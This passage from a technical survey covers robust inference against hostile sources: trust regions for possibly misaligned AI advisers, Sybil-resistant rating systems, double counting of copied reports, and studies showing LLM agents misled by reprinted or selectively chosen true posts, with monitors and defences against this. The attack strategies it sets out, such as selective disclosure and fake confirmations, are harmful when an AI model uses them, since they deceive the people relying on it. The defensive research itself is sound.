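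Applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set separately can make an agent abandon a good plan. Diffractor and Kosoy give an example in which a fair coin lands, the agent sees it and says "heads" or "tails", and one of two reward schemes applies:

- COPY pays 1 if the agent names the side that the coin shows, and 0 otherwise.
- REVERSE HEADS pays 0.5 if the coin shows tails. If it shows heads, saying "tails" pays 1 and saying "heads" pays 0.

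Always saying "tails" has an expected reward of 0.5 under COPY and 0.75 under REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.5. Naming the side shown guarantees only 0.25. But once the coin shows heads, each answer gets a reward of 1 under one scheme and 0 under the other, so an agent that considers only what can still happen sees no difference between the two answers.

The infra-Bayesian update also records the expected reward from the outcomes that did not occur. If the agent would have said "tails" on tails, that reward is 0.5 under COPY and 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS. When the agent adds it to the expected reward from heads, saying "tails" has a worst case of 0.5 and saying "heads" has a worst case of 0.25, so the agent keeps to its plan.

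Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write each element of a hypothesis as a pair (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is its weight and b is the recorded reward. After an observation L, the pair becomes

(λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

The first part keeps only the histories that agree with L. The second adds the expected reward g from all other histories, and the agent then rescales the whole set. If a hypothesis contains only one distribution, this procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

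The same method keeps the anonymous post from changing the agent's decision about the bet. Accepting the bet regardless of the verdict gains 1 on average, however the author's verdicts relate to the truth. Suppose the post says "safe" and the agent also counts what it would have gained or lost had the post said "unsafe". Accepting then has a total value of 1 in every case, while refusing has a worst case of −0.5, so the agent takes the bet even though the conditional probabilities still range from 0 to 1.

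An agent that plans for the worst case can still become less cautious as it learns. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies an agent that makes repeated decisions against an adversary who can adapt to its past actions. The paper measures how far the agent's total reward falls short of what it could have guaranteed had it known the true hypothesis. In one class of problems, this shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of decisions, so the average shortfall per decision approaches zero. If several hypotheses are true, the agent does about as well as the most favourable of them guarantees. It can therefore start with broad suspicion and learn that some sources are constrained.

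Appel and Kosoy do not offer an efficient algorithm. Aryal and colleagues have built a first working agent for problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state, which are far simpler than judging documents. In an environment where some uncertainty has no known probabilities, it had a smaller worst-case shortfall than classical reinforcement learning agents.

### Deception about goals

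An agent can also be wrong about what it should pursue. A proposal in alignment theory treats this error as the work of an adversary with limited power to deceive the agent about its true goal. The adversary can make either one bad option look excellent or many options look slightly better or worse than they are.

Suppose an agent has a thousand possible actions, and the adversary can add a total of 100 points to their apparent values. An agent that always takes the best-looking action can lose the full 100, because the adversary can add all the points to one worthless action. If the agent instead picks at random from the 100 best-looking actions, the average overstatement among them is at most 1 point. As with Huber's estimator, this protection makes the agent do worse when there is no adversary, because it gives up the difference between the best action and the average of the top hundred.

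Critics reply that describing what the adversary can do may be no easier than listing the goals the agent might have. The same difficulty arises in choosing ε for a contaminated prior. The protection also weakens over a series of decisions. If an agent picks from the top tenth of actions at each step, a particular sequence of k actions can be up to 10ᵏ times as likely as it would be under random choice, and the limit on possible damage grows by the same factor.

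## How far should an agent follow a source that may be hostile?

An agent can also apply worst-case reasoning to a single source that it cannot check. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) study an agent who has to act after one report from an adviser, such as an AI system. With probability α the adviser is aligned and reports what it believes. Otherwise it is misaligned and can send any message, and the agent assumes it will send the most harmful one. The agent knows α and how often an aligned adviser would hold each belief, but not whether this adviser is aligned.

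### The trust region

Dworczak and Smolin prove that any optimal rule for such an agent is equivalent to choosing a trust region, a set of reported beliefs that the agent takes at face value. When a report falls outside the region, the agent acts as if the adviser had reported a belief on the boundary. For a claim that is either true or false, the region is an interval around the prior probability, so the agent clips extreme reports to the nearer end. If the agent also has independent evidence, it has no reason to discount that evidence and combines it with the clipped report by Bayes' rule.

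Suppose an agent must score a software library's safety from 0 to 1. Its penalty is the squared distance between the score and the truth, which is 1 if the library is safe and 0 if it is not. The best score is the probability that the library is safe. The prior is 50%, and an honest adviser's belief is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0% and 100%. An agent that ignores the adviser gives a score of 0.5, for an expected penalty of 0.25. If the adviser is certain to be honest, an agent that follows the advice has an expected penalty of 0.167.

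Now let α be 0.9. Suppose the agent adopts every reported probability as its own. A hostile adviser who thinks the library is probably unsafe then reports 100%, and one who thinks it is probably safe reports 0%. The expected penalty from hostile advice is 0.75. Averaged over honest and hostile advisers, the penalty is 0.225, only slightly lower than with no adviser.

To find the upper end h of the trust region, consider who sends reports above it. Honest advisers send them with probability α(1 − h), and their average belief is (1 + h)/2. Hostile advisers send them when they actually believe the probability is below 50%. This happens with probability (1 − α)/2, and their average belief is 1/4. The region is optimal when the average belief behind these reports is exactly h:

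α(1 − h)(1 + h)/2 + (1 − α)/8 = h[α(1 − h) + (1 − α)/2]

The solution is

h = [1 + α − √(1 + α − 2α²)] / (2α)

and the lower end is 1 − h. For α = 0.9, the region runs from 24% to 76%. About 19% of the reports above 76% come from hostile advisers, although only 10% of all advisers are hostile.

| Probability that the adviser is honest (α) | Trust region | Worst-case penalty with the trust region | Worst-case penalty at face value |
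|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% only | 0.250 | 0.458 |
| 60% | 45% to 55% | 0.247 | 0.400 |
| 70% | 39% to 61% | 0.239 | 0.342 |
| 80% | 33% to 67% | 0.225 | 0.283 |
| 90% | 24% to 76% | 0.203 | 0.225 |
| 99% | 8% to 92% | 0.172 | 0.173 |

When α is 80%, an agent that believes everything the adviser says does worse than one that ignores the adviser, and an agent with a trust region does better than both. When α is 50% or less, the trust region shrinks to the prior, so the agent ignores the adviser. Dworczak and Smolin prove that this happens in every two-state problem of this kind, and that the trust region widens steadily as α rises above 50%.

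The hostile adviser has much the same role here as the least favourable pair in Huber's theory of clipped likelihood ratios. It can spread its false reports so that the correct belief after any report above 76% is exactly 76%. An agent that expects this strategy and applies Bayes' rule will therefore stay within the trust region without having to commit to it in advance.

The cap is much tighter than the one for the forged security audit. A report from an adviser who is 99% likely to be honest can multiply the odds by only about 11, whereas the audit, with a 1% chance of forgery, could multiply them by about 50. The caps differ because a genuine audit appeared half the time if the library was safe, but an honest adviser is more than 92% sure of safety only 8% of the time. A few hostile reports are therefore enough to dilute the honest ones. An agent should be more suspicious of certainty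 in a field where honest experts are rarely certain.

A similar result can hold when a source has aims other than harm. Dworczak and Smolin point to a model by Alonso and Padró i Miquel in which two opposed interest groups can replace honest signals, one to push public opinion up and the other to push it down. Citizens in that model also take messages within a middle interval at face value and treat messages outside it as if they lay at its ends.

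Dworczak and Smolin give the example of a model that uses a scan to estimate the probability that a tumour is malignant. A hospital would use estimates within the trusted range as reported and replace any outside it with the nearest end of the range. A doctor could still become nearly certain, but only with support from other sources, such as further tests.

### What the stakes change

Huber's cap depends on the two hypotheses and the contamination fraction, but the trust region also depends on what the agent will do with its belief. Let U(m) be the expected payoff of an agent whose belief m is correct and who acts on it as well as possible. If the agent acts on a different belief m′, it loses

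D(m, m′) = U(m) − U(m′) − U′(m′)(m − m′)

This is the Bregman distance from m to m′. It equals (m − m′)² for the safety score and relative entropy for an agent whose payoff is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome.

When a report lies outside the region, the agent replaces it with the belief in the region at the smallest Bregman distance. This substitution would do the least harm if the report were honest. A hostile adviser steers the agent to the belief in the region farthest from the adviser's own. With two states, that belief is always an endpoint of the region. With more states, the region can have a complicated shape, and Dworczak and Smolin do not expect a tractable general solution.

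The region extends further towards beliefs at which new information changes the agent's action only a little. Suppose errors in the safety score do ten times as much harm if the library is unsafe. At even odds, the agent then already gives a score of 0.09, so another warning can hardly lower it, while false reassurance can raise it a lot. With α = 0.9, the trust region moves from 23.8–76.2% to 22.6–75.4%, so the agent accepts slightly stronger warnings and limits reassurance slightly more. Even an unlimited ratio would only move the region to about 22.2–75.3%. The agent's estimate of α matters much more in this example.

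### Yes-or-no decisions

The trust region can work very differently when the agent has only two possible actions and no evidence of its own. In the earlier library example, installing gained 1 if the library was safe and lost 9 if it was not, so it was worthwhile only above a 90% probability of safety. The adviser's honest beliefs are again spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Let G be the average gain from installing when the honest belief is above 90%, and L the average loss from installing when it is below 90%, with all other cases counted as zero in each average. Here G is 0.05 and L is 4.05.

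If the agent follows the advice, an honest adviser earns it G on average. A hostile adviser recommends installing exactly when it expects a loss, which costs the agent L. The guaranteed payoff is therefore

αG − (1 − α)L

This is positive only if α is above L/(L + G), which is 98.8%. Below that level the agent should ignore the adviser, and above it the agent should install whenever the report exceeds 90%.

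Partial trust does not help, because a hostile adviser needs only one report that leads to installation. Once one exists, the agent loses nothing more by accepting others, and it gains from the honest ones. Dworczak and Smolin prove that such two-action problems lead to all-or-nothing trust except in special cases, and that the threshold is never below one half. The threshold is max(L, G)/(L + G), so advice is hardest to use when one action is much better than the other on average.

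An agent can avoid this all-or-nothing choice by gathering evidence of its own. The adviser's report then no longer settles the decision, and a slightly higher belief changes the decision only when the agent's other evidence was nearly sufficient. Dworczak and Smolin show that if this evidence is varied enough, even an agent with few possible actions benefits from every small improvement in its information, so the trust region can again open gradually.

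### When a mostly hostile source is still useful

With more than two possible states, an agent can sometimes benefit from an adviser who is more likely to be hostile than honest. Suppose exactly one of ten libraries is compromised, each equally likely, and the adviser knows which. The agent can inspect only one. If the adviser is honest with probability 20%, inspecting the library they name finds the compromised one at least 20% of the time, whatever a hostile adviser does. Choosing at random finds it 10% of the time.

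Dworczak and Smolin call the level of α above which an adviser can be useful the minimal viable alignment, which is one tenth in this example. To make the reports worthless, a hostile adviser would have to keep the probability of hearing each library's name the same whichever library is compromised. But an honest adviser names library k with probability α when k is compromised, so the probability of hearing that name must always be at least α. The ten probabilities add up to one, so the hostile adviser can succeed only if α is at most one tenth.

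For N states, the minimal viable alignment lies between 1/N and 1/2. It is 1/2 with two states because a hostile adviser can always give the opposite answer. If the possible answers are ten libraries, the right answer has no single opposite, and a liar has to divide its lies among the nine wrong names.

Having many states does not guarantee a low threshold, though. If honest beliefs are spread symmetrically around a centre, a hostile adviser can report the belief on the opposite side. In Dworczak and Smolin's symmetric example, the threshold is one half regardless of N. The threshold also cannot fall below one half when the agent has only two actions and no evidence of its own. An agent dealing with a doubtful source can therefore gain more from asking "which of these ten?" than "is it this one?", provided it can act on the answer.

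All of these results assume that α is known. An agent has to guess α for a source it meets only once, but if it hears from the same source many times, it can decide how much influence to give the source based on its record.

### Influence that a source has to earn

Websites that recommend products or articles had this problem early on, because anyone with something to promote could open accounts and post ratings. At the article site Digg, a market developed in which people paid users to vote for their articles. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe the influence limiter, a defence that caps the damage a rater can do at the good the rater has already done, plus a small allowance.

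The system gives each rater a budget, which starts at the allowance c/n. Here n is the number of fake identities an attacker might control, and c is the total damage that the system's designer will tolerate. For each item, the system then takes these steps:

1. It records its forecast before the rater's report.
2. It moves the forecast towards the report, but only so far that the greatest possible increase in error does not exceed the rater's budget.
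3. When it learns the true outcome, it works out how much this move reduced or increased the error.
4. It adds any reduction to the budget and subtracts any increase.

For squared error on forecasts between 0 and 1, moving a forecast a share s of the way towards a report can raise the error by at most s, so the system can set s equal to the budget, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose c is 1 and n is 100, which gives each new rater a budget of 0.01. The forecast before each report is 0.5, with an error of 0.25. A rater gives ten correct ratings, each with complete certainty, and then two false ones.

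| Rating | Share of the way moved | Forecast probability of the true outcome | Change in error | Budget afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.0% | 0.505 | −0.005 | 0.015 |
| 2 (correct) | 1.5% | 0.507 | −0.007 | 0.022 |
| 5 (correct) | 5.0% | 0.525 | −0.024 | 0.074 |
| 10 (correct) | 34% | 0.670 | −0.141 | 0.482 |
| 11 (false) | 48% | 0.259 | +0.299 | 0.183 |
| 12 (false) | 18% | 0.409 | +0.100 | 0.083 |

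The ten correct ratings reduce the total error by 0.472, and the two false ones add back 0.399. However long the rater keeps lying, the false ratings can add at most 0.482 in total, so the rater's net damage is at most the original allowance of 0.01. A hundred such identities can do net damage of at most 1.

Resnick and Sami call a system (n, c)-robust if an attacker with at most n identities cannot do more than c total damage. The influence limiter meets this standard under mild technical assumptions about the attack, without assuming anything about how many raters are honest. It also gives raters who want influence a reason to be accurate, because they can gain influence only through accurate ratings.

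The influence limiter raises a rater's cap as their record improves, whereas Huber's cap stays fixed however reliable an observation's source has been. A good source can therefore eventually have its full effect, but an attacker can also do serious damage on one item after helping on others. Resnick and Sami accept this risk because they limit net damage over all items.

That may be the wrong standard for an agent whose decisions differ greatly in importance. An attacker could earn a budget with correct reports about trivial libraries, then use it on a false report about one that handles passwords. The agent can reduce this danger by weighting each error by what is at stake. If an item has a weight of 100, the rater would need a hundred times the usual budget to move the forecast equally far, so accuracy on trivial items would give the rater very little influence over it.

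### The information cost

The small starting budget also holds back honest newcomers. In the example with 100 possible fake identities, a rater who is always right needs 13 ratings to earn full influence. With 10,000 possible identities, the starting budget is 0.0001 and the same rater needs 24 ratings. With a million, the rater needs 36. The number of ratings needed grows logarithmically, so each hundredfold increase in possible identities adds about the same number of ratings.

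Resnick and Sami prove that the total information their method discards from an honest rater is at most on the order of log(n/c). In a separate paper, *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* (2008), they prove that any (n, c)-robust system must, in the worst case, discard this order of information from every honest rater.

The proof rests on the difficulty of telling a new expert from a lucky guesser. Suppose every item is equally likely to be good or bad, and an attacker's identities rate at random. Each identity has a 1 in 1,024 chance of rating its first ten items correctly, so if the attacker has a thousand identities, about one will probably have a perfect record. A system that gives full influence after ten correct ratings will therefore trust some guessers, whose next ratings are as likely to be wrong as right. With a million identities, the same thing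 happens after twenty items. A robust system has to withhold influence from all new raters, including real experts, until luck can no longer plausibly explain their records.

A system that could withstand an unlimited number of identities would therefore have to ignore every honest rater, which would make it useless. An agent that reads anonymous web pages has nearly the same problem. If publishing under a new name is free, the agent cannot safely give new names any allowance, so it needs some other information about who is behind them.

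### Learning for users who cannot identify each other

*Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (Christiano, 2017) considers a system that makes decisions for many users and learns from their feedback. Its example is a marketplace that recommends merchants, where a dishonest merchant can pay people to leave good reviews. Companies that train language models on human ratings face a similar problem. In each round, the system makes a decision for one user, whose identity it knows, by following one of several policies. The user then reports the loss. An unknown set H of users report their losses honestly, and the rest can report anything.

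Christiano measures success by the honest users' regret, which is their total loss minus the loss they would have had if they had all followed the single policy that was best for them in hindsight. Total reported loss is a poor measure because manipulative users can report whatever they like.

The algorithm could achieve low regret easily if it knew H, since it could ignore everyone else's reports. Instead, it gives each policy a filter that learns which users' rounds the policy should take part in. The filter favours the rounds in which the policy did better than the system as a whole. The guarantee then follows in two steps:

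- Each filter does almost as well as one that selected exactly the honest users' rounds. If some policy beat the system by a wide margin for the honest users, it would therefore also beat the system by a wide margin in the rounds its filter selected.
- The system learns from every policy's results in the rounds its filter selects, so no policy can keep beating it there by a wide margin.

No policy can therefore do much better than the system for the honest users.

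In the simplest version, the extra regret per user is roughly proportional to √(kf), where k is the number of decisions per user and f is the share of users who are manipulative. If 10% of users are manipulative, the extra regret is about 1 after ten decisions and 10 after a thousand, ignoring the constant factor, so the average extra loss per decision falls from about 0.1 to 0.01. The bound gives little protection to a user who makes only one or two decisions.

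With only honest users, a system that learns which of X policies is best over T decisions has total regret of order √(T log X). By Christiano's theorem, M manipulative users increase this to order √(T(M + log X)). Up to constant factors, each manipulative user therefore adds as much regret as multiplying the number of candidate policies by a fixed amount.

The guarantee holds for every possible set H at once, so a group of users with unusual tastes gets the same protection as a group of honest users surrounded by liars. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) studies an earlier version of the problem, in which users accept or reject each proposed interaction and receive a payoff between −1 and 1 if they accept. The protocol works even when a large majority of users are malicious, and it approaches optimal behaviour after a constant number of interactions per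 user.

This is consistent with the rule that no estimator can withstand an attacker who controls half the data. An estimator produces one answer for everyone, so the larger group can determine it. Christiano's systems decide separately for each user and check the results against that user's own experience, which other people's false reports cannot change.

### Knowing who is connected to whom

Christiano gets a stronger bound by using a graph of relationships between users, such as friendships on a social network. An attacker can create accounts easily but has to persuade honest people to connect with them. Manipulative users may therefore make up a far smaller share of honest users' links than of all users. The new bound essentially replaces the share of users with the share of links. If the share of links is 0.1% instead of 10%, the extra regret falls by a factor of ten, and the guarantee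 can be meaningful even for a user's first decision.

This works only if the network is dense. The full theorem adds a term (log d)/d to the share of links, where d is the number of links per user. With ten links each, this term is 0.23, which is larger than the 10% of manipulative users that the graph was supposed to improve on. With a thousand links each, it is 0.007. An agent that reads documents might use citations from established publications as links, but only if an attacker cannot easily buy or forge them.

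Pooling experience also becomes much harder when there are many actions and the system observes only the result of the one it chose. Christiano constructs a case in which one action would have been perfect for a large group of honest users, yet any algorithm has a high average loss for them until each user has made about half as many decisions as there are actions. In such cases, a robust system does hardly better than users who learn alone. Pooling is therefore more promising when there are few actions, or when the agent can later find out how each action would have turned out.

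### Damage that the agent does not observe

The influence limiter holds a rater responsible only for the immediate change in the forecast, but a false rating can also change how the system interprets later ones. If the software infers people's tastes from who agrees with whom, an attacker's rating can make it draw the wrong conclusion from the next honest rating. The limiter then counts the resulting error against the honest rater. Resnick and Sami consider this threat more serious in recommender systems than in markets, because an attacker who knows the algorithm can easily predict the effects of a rating.

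Kutty and Sami (2011), in *Bounded-Regret Sequential Learning using Prediction Markets*, allow for such attacks. Raters in their model work like traders who bet a budget on changes to a forecast. Repeating an earlier report earns nothing, because a trader profits only by improving the current forecast. An attacker can act at any time and can use everything honest raters have already reported, including to build a reputation to use later. The total regret is still bounded, even compared with an algorithm that knows which raters are honest.

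However, the regret bound requires more information about outcomes. For a coin of unknown bias, the system would have to learn the bias itself after each item, not just how one flip lands. The model also assumes that honest reports are random draws from a known type of distribution and that the system starts with the correct prior.

Christiano's guarantee also depends on how well honest users can judge outcomes, because it covers only the losses they report. A user who installs a library with a hidden back door may report that it works perfectly. The system will then count the recommendation as a success and follow similar advice more readily in future.

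An agent that reads documents often never learns whether they were true, or learns only after an irreversible mistake. Its own choices also affect which outcomes it sees. If it installs a library because of false praise, it may discover the fault and reduce the source's budget. But it never finds out that a warning was false if it rejects the library, so the source keeps its full budget. Resnick and Sami list this kind of selection bias as an open problem. Until it is solved, an agent that relies on track records needs to test some of the options it has been warned against, for example by running a rejected library in an isolated environment.

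## When is a limit on single inputs not enough?

A cap on each input does not limit how many inputs an attacker can send. With a cap of c nats, k forged inputs can move the agent's log-odds by up to kc. At the cap of 1.58 nats from the normal example, three forged observations take an agent from even odds to more than 100:1. Nine move its log-odds as far as the forged security audit did at face value. An attacker who can easily produce inputs can therefore move the log-odds as far as they like under any cap above zero, unless honest inputs arrive fast enough to offset the forged ones.

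### When most of the data is bad

As shown earlier, an attacker who controls half of the data can make it look the same under two different true values. For example, half of the reports on how long a library takes to load a file may centre on 2 seconds and the other half on 8, whether the true time is 2 seconds or 8. A rule that answers "2 seconds" with probability p is right with probability p if the true time is 2 seconds and with probability at most 1 − p if it is 8, so no rule can guarantee more than a 50% chance of being right in both cases.

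An attacker with 80% of the reports can do the same by making a quarter of the forged reports imitate the honest reports from the opposite world. The rest can contain anything, as long as it is the same in both worlds.

In *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016), Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant asked whether this symmetry is the only real obstacle. If it is, an agent that cannot find the one right answer may still be able to return a short list that contains it. Balcan and colleagues introduced this approach, called list-decodable learning, in 2008. The 2016 paper gave efficient methods for it that work on data with many coordinates, even when only a small share α is honest.

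The list needs about 1/α entries. If 20% of the reports are honest, an attacker can arrange the data in five equal clusters, any of which could be the honest one. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, show that the list need not be much longer, with a short proof based on *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (2017). For normally distributed data, the proof runs as follows:

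1. A candidate belongs on the list only if a share α of the data could have come from it.
2. If the candidates lie far enough apart, at least half of each candidate's share lies closer to that candidate than to any other.
3. Each candidate therefore has at least α/2 of the data to itself. These parts cannot add up to more than the whole, so there are at most 2/α candidates, or ten when 20% of the data is honest.

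"Far enough apart" here means a constant times √log(1/α) standard deviations, and the best answer on such a list can be wrong by about that much. A longer list can contain a more accurate answer. Chen and colleagues prove that reducing the error to r standard deviations requires about exp(c log²(1/α)/r²) entries, where c is a constant, regardless of how many coordinates the data has.

An agent can then use a little trusted data to pick out the right entry. Charikar and colleagues expect about log(m) verified observations to be enough for m candidates. Bahng and Zhang point out that even one clean observation can be enough, although it would be too noisy to estimate the answer by itself. An agent with ten candidate loading times, several seconds apart, could choose among them by timing the library once. List-decoding doesn't help with a yes-or-no claim, because the list "true, false" always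 contains the right answer.

### Copies and multiple identities

Wittgenstein describes a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) uses this example to explain double counting. Two different newspapers that rely on the same wire report provide more evidence than two copies of one paper, but less than two independent reports.

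An attacker can create such false confirmation deliberately with many fake identities, a tactic that John Douceur described in 2002 as a Sybil attack.

An agent may not be able to tell from the reports alone whether they are copies. Bara (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* with a simple example. A claim has a prior probability of 50%, and two reports support it, each from a source that is right 70% of the time. If the second report is a copy of the first, the claim's probability is 0.700. If the reports are independent, it is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 0.845. An agent that sees only the reports must give the same answer in both cases, so it is off by at least 0.072 in one of them.

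Counting everything from one source as a single report can also be a mistake. Suppose a document's error has variance σ² and each reader adds an independent error with variance ν². The precision of m readings is m/(ν² + mσ²), which never exceeds 1/σ². If the two variances are equal, ten readings are worth about 1.8 independent reports, and no number of readings is worth more than two.

Bara tested this with a small language model that estimated fictional companies' revenue from short memos. When a method treated all the estimates as independent, its 95% intervals contained the true value 94% of the time with one estimate, but only 26% of the time with 32 estimates from the same memo. With 16 estimates from 16 separate memos, it did as well as a method that kept track of the sources. The model also tended to repeat its reading errors, with a correlation of 0.72, so rereading a memo helped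 less than the formula for independent errors predicts. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that agents that share a model family or document collection may add much less information than their number suggests.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate exact weights for yes-or-no claims. Three agreeing reports from one source, each 65% reliable, are worth the following number of independent reports:

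| Correlation between the reports' errors | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth in independent reports | 3 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1 |

Shao and colleagues then told language models to count each source only once. When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in every case, and their answers moved further from the correct probabilities. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with independent errors, but it improved when the reports were exact copies. An agent therefore needs to estimate how strongly its reports depend on each other before it discounts them.

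In news, copying is common and mostly innocent. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that at least 19% of 200,000 English articles nearly matched an article from another outlet. They then used false claims about invented people to test whether language models treat copies as confirmation. When three outlets carried the same text instead of one, the share of false claims accepted rose from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4. Adding a note that all three reports were reprints of one story made no significant difference for either of these small models. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the false claims without the note and none with it.

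Metales and colleagues defend the model by showing it only one report from each group of copies. In a test with claims inserted into real articles, this cut phi4's acceptance of copied lies from around 60% to 9% and its acceptance of true claims by 2.4 percentage points.

The defence depends on recognising copies. Comparing the wording found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the versions rewritten by language models. A second test measures how many of the names in a report are missing from an earlier, similar one. It separated rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but it recognised only 17% of naturally occurring derivative articles. In Bara's experiments, a method that grouped reports by similarity was easy to mislead. Changing the wording altered its estimate of the number of sources by 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the real number altered it by 0.04.

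Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared wording. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) describes earlier work that used them to detect copying between websites. Suppose each site is wrong 10% of the time and each question has ten equally likely wrong answers. Two independent sites give the same wrong answer to one question in 1,000, whereas a site and its copy do so for one question in ten. A shared mistake is therefore 100 times as likely if one site copied the other, while a shared right answer is only 1.1 times as likely. The agent has to know the right answers to some questions to use this method, and an attacker can avoid detection by making accounts differ on everything except the claim that matters.

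Records of where reports came from can show that two reports share a source but, as Bara notes, they cannot prove that the reports have nothing in common, and anyone who gains influence by seeming independent has a reason to falsify the records. Metales and colleagues also leave open the case of outlets that coordinate on a lie without copying each other. If an agent suspects that one actor is behind several reports, it can apply a single cap to the whole group, as it effectively did when one forger might have written both audits.

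### True evidence that someone has chosen

An adviser flips a coin 100 times and shows an agent ten of the flips, all heads. The agent wants to know whether the coin is fair or lands heads 75% of the time. Each head is 1.5 times as probable if the coin is biased, so ten heads seem to favour bias by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. For 1% contamination, Huber's cap only lowers the ratio for each head from 1.5 to 1.47 and the total from 58 to 47.

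But a fair coin almost always gives at least ten heads in 100 flips, so the adviser could have shown ten heads with either coin. If the agent takes this into account, the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1. The table gives the ratio for other numbers of flips, assuming that the adviser shows ten heads whenever at least ten flips land heads.

| Flips that the adviser made | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 100 |
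|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio in favour of the biased coin | 58 | 20 | 5.6 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

So the strength of the evidence depends on how many flips the adviser made, which the agent may not know. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) defines a receiver's naive belief as what they would believe if they thought the sender had disclosed every result. For the ten heads, the naive belief is based on 58 to 1.

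Economists have studied a more sceptical reading, which *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) traces to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. If the agent knows there were 100 flips and that the adviser could have shown any of them, it can assume that every missing flip was a tail. The adviser then does best to show every head. A fair coin gives about 50 heads, and 50 heads with 50 presumed tails favour the fair coin by about 1.8 million to one. This works only if the agent knows how much evidence exists, which it rarely does when reading the web.

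With text, a reader can also add connections that none of the sources reported. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, using 1,090 rumours about six public events. They gave language models feeds of posts that were each consistent with the record but did not establish the rumour. Each model first interpreted the feed, then judged whether it supported the rumour. In one feed, a count of 13 people appeared alongside reports of hostages in a café, and a model concluded that there were 13 hostages.

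Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. All 14 were older or much smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so the rates may differ for those. A majority vote of five runs still accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A separate model that saw the feed and all five reports accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%. The five runs had all read the same posts, so their agreement added little evidence.

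Limiting the most influential post would help only a little. In a separate set of 223 misleading feeds, Hu and colleagues deleted the post that had the strongest effect when a model read it alone. This reversed the model's acceptance in 15.5% of the feeds on average, compared with 4.8% when they deleted another post at random. In artificial worlds where they could check every fact, posts that did establish a claim produced similar patterns of influence, so a cap on influence would also weaken sound evidence.

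Hu and colleagues propose a monitor that checks whether any post directly supports the claim. Reports of delays and crowded terminals make it plausible that an airport has closed, but an accurate official notice would establish it. The monitor raises an alarm when a feed strongly promotes a claim that no single post establishes. It flagged 91.1% of the misleading feeds and 4.4% of ordinary feeds about the same events.

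When four models received these warnings and could also answer "uncertain", their decisions about which claims to accept became more accurate by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. Some of this gain may come from the "uncertain" option, which was missing from the comparison condition. The monitor judges each post separately, so it misses claims that follow only from several posts together. It found direct support in only 38.8% of the feeds that Hu and colleagues built around true claims.

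### Small errors in many dimensions

An agent may need to estimate many quantities at once, such as a user's preferences on thousands of topics. An attacker can then shift each estimate by an amount too small to notice, and the shifts add up.

Suppose each honest data point has 10,000 independent coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, and 1% of the points are bad. If the agent takes the median of each coordinate, each median can be off by about 0.0127. By Pythagoras's theorem, the whole estimate can then be off by 0.0127 × √10,000, or 1.27. In general, if a fraction ε of the points are bad, the error for d coordinates is of order ε√d. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain that most natural extensions of the median have this problem. Tukey's version avoids it by considering the data from every direction, but no known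 method can compute it efficiently when there are many coordinates.

Discarding distant points does not work either. With 10,000 coordinates, honest points lie about 100 standard deviations from the centre, because their squared coordinates add up to about 10,000. An attacker can place every bad point at the same distance by setting each coordinate one standard deviation above its true mean. Neither the distance nor any single coordinate then looks suspicious, but if 1% of the points are bad, the mean of all the points moves by 1% of 100 standard deviations, or one standard deviation.

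The bad points can move the mean this far only if they are all shifted in the same direction, which raises the variance in that direction, from 1 to about 100 in the example. In general, if a share ε of bad points moves the mean by δ, those points must lie δ/ε away on average in that direction, so they add at least ε(δ/ε)², or δ²/ε, to the variance. If no direction has unusually high variance, the mean must be close to the truth.

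Two groups published the first efficient methods for this problem in 2016. One of the papers, *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016), introduced a filtering algorithm, which in simplified form works like this:

1. Calculate the mean of the points and find the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is about what clean data would show, return the mean.
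3. Otherwise, remove or down-weight the points that lie furthest out in that direction, and start again.

The algorithm will remove some honest points, but its cut-off keeps their number small compared with the bad ones. It can also leave in bad points whose effects cancel out. For data with known variance and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, efficient methods of this kind have an error of order ε√log(1/ε), about 0.02 in the example before a constant factor. The error does not grow with the number of coordinates. If the agent knows only an upper limit on the variance, the error is of order √ε, or 0.1 in the example.

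*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) reports that a direct implementation of the first version often removed no outliers in realistic cases, and presents a version that works with hundreds of coordinates. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, 2026) analyses simple methods that repeatedly adjust the weight of each point. Its guarantees hold when less than about a third of the data is bad. Above one third, such a method can settle on weights that are far from the best, even though no small adjustment improves them.

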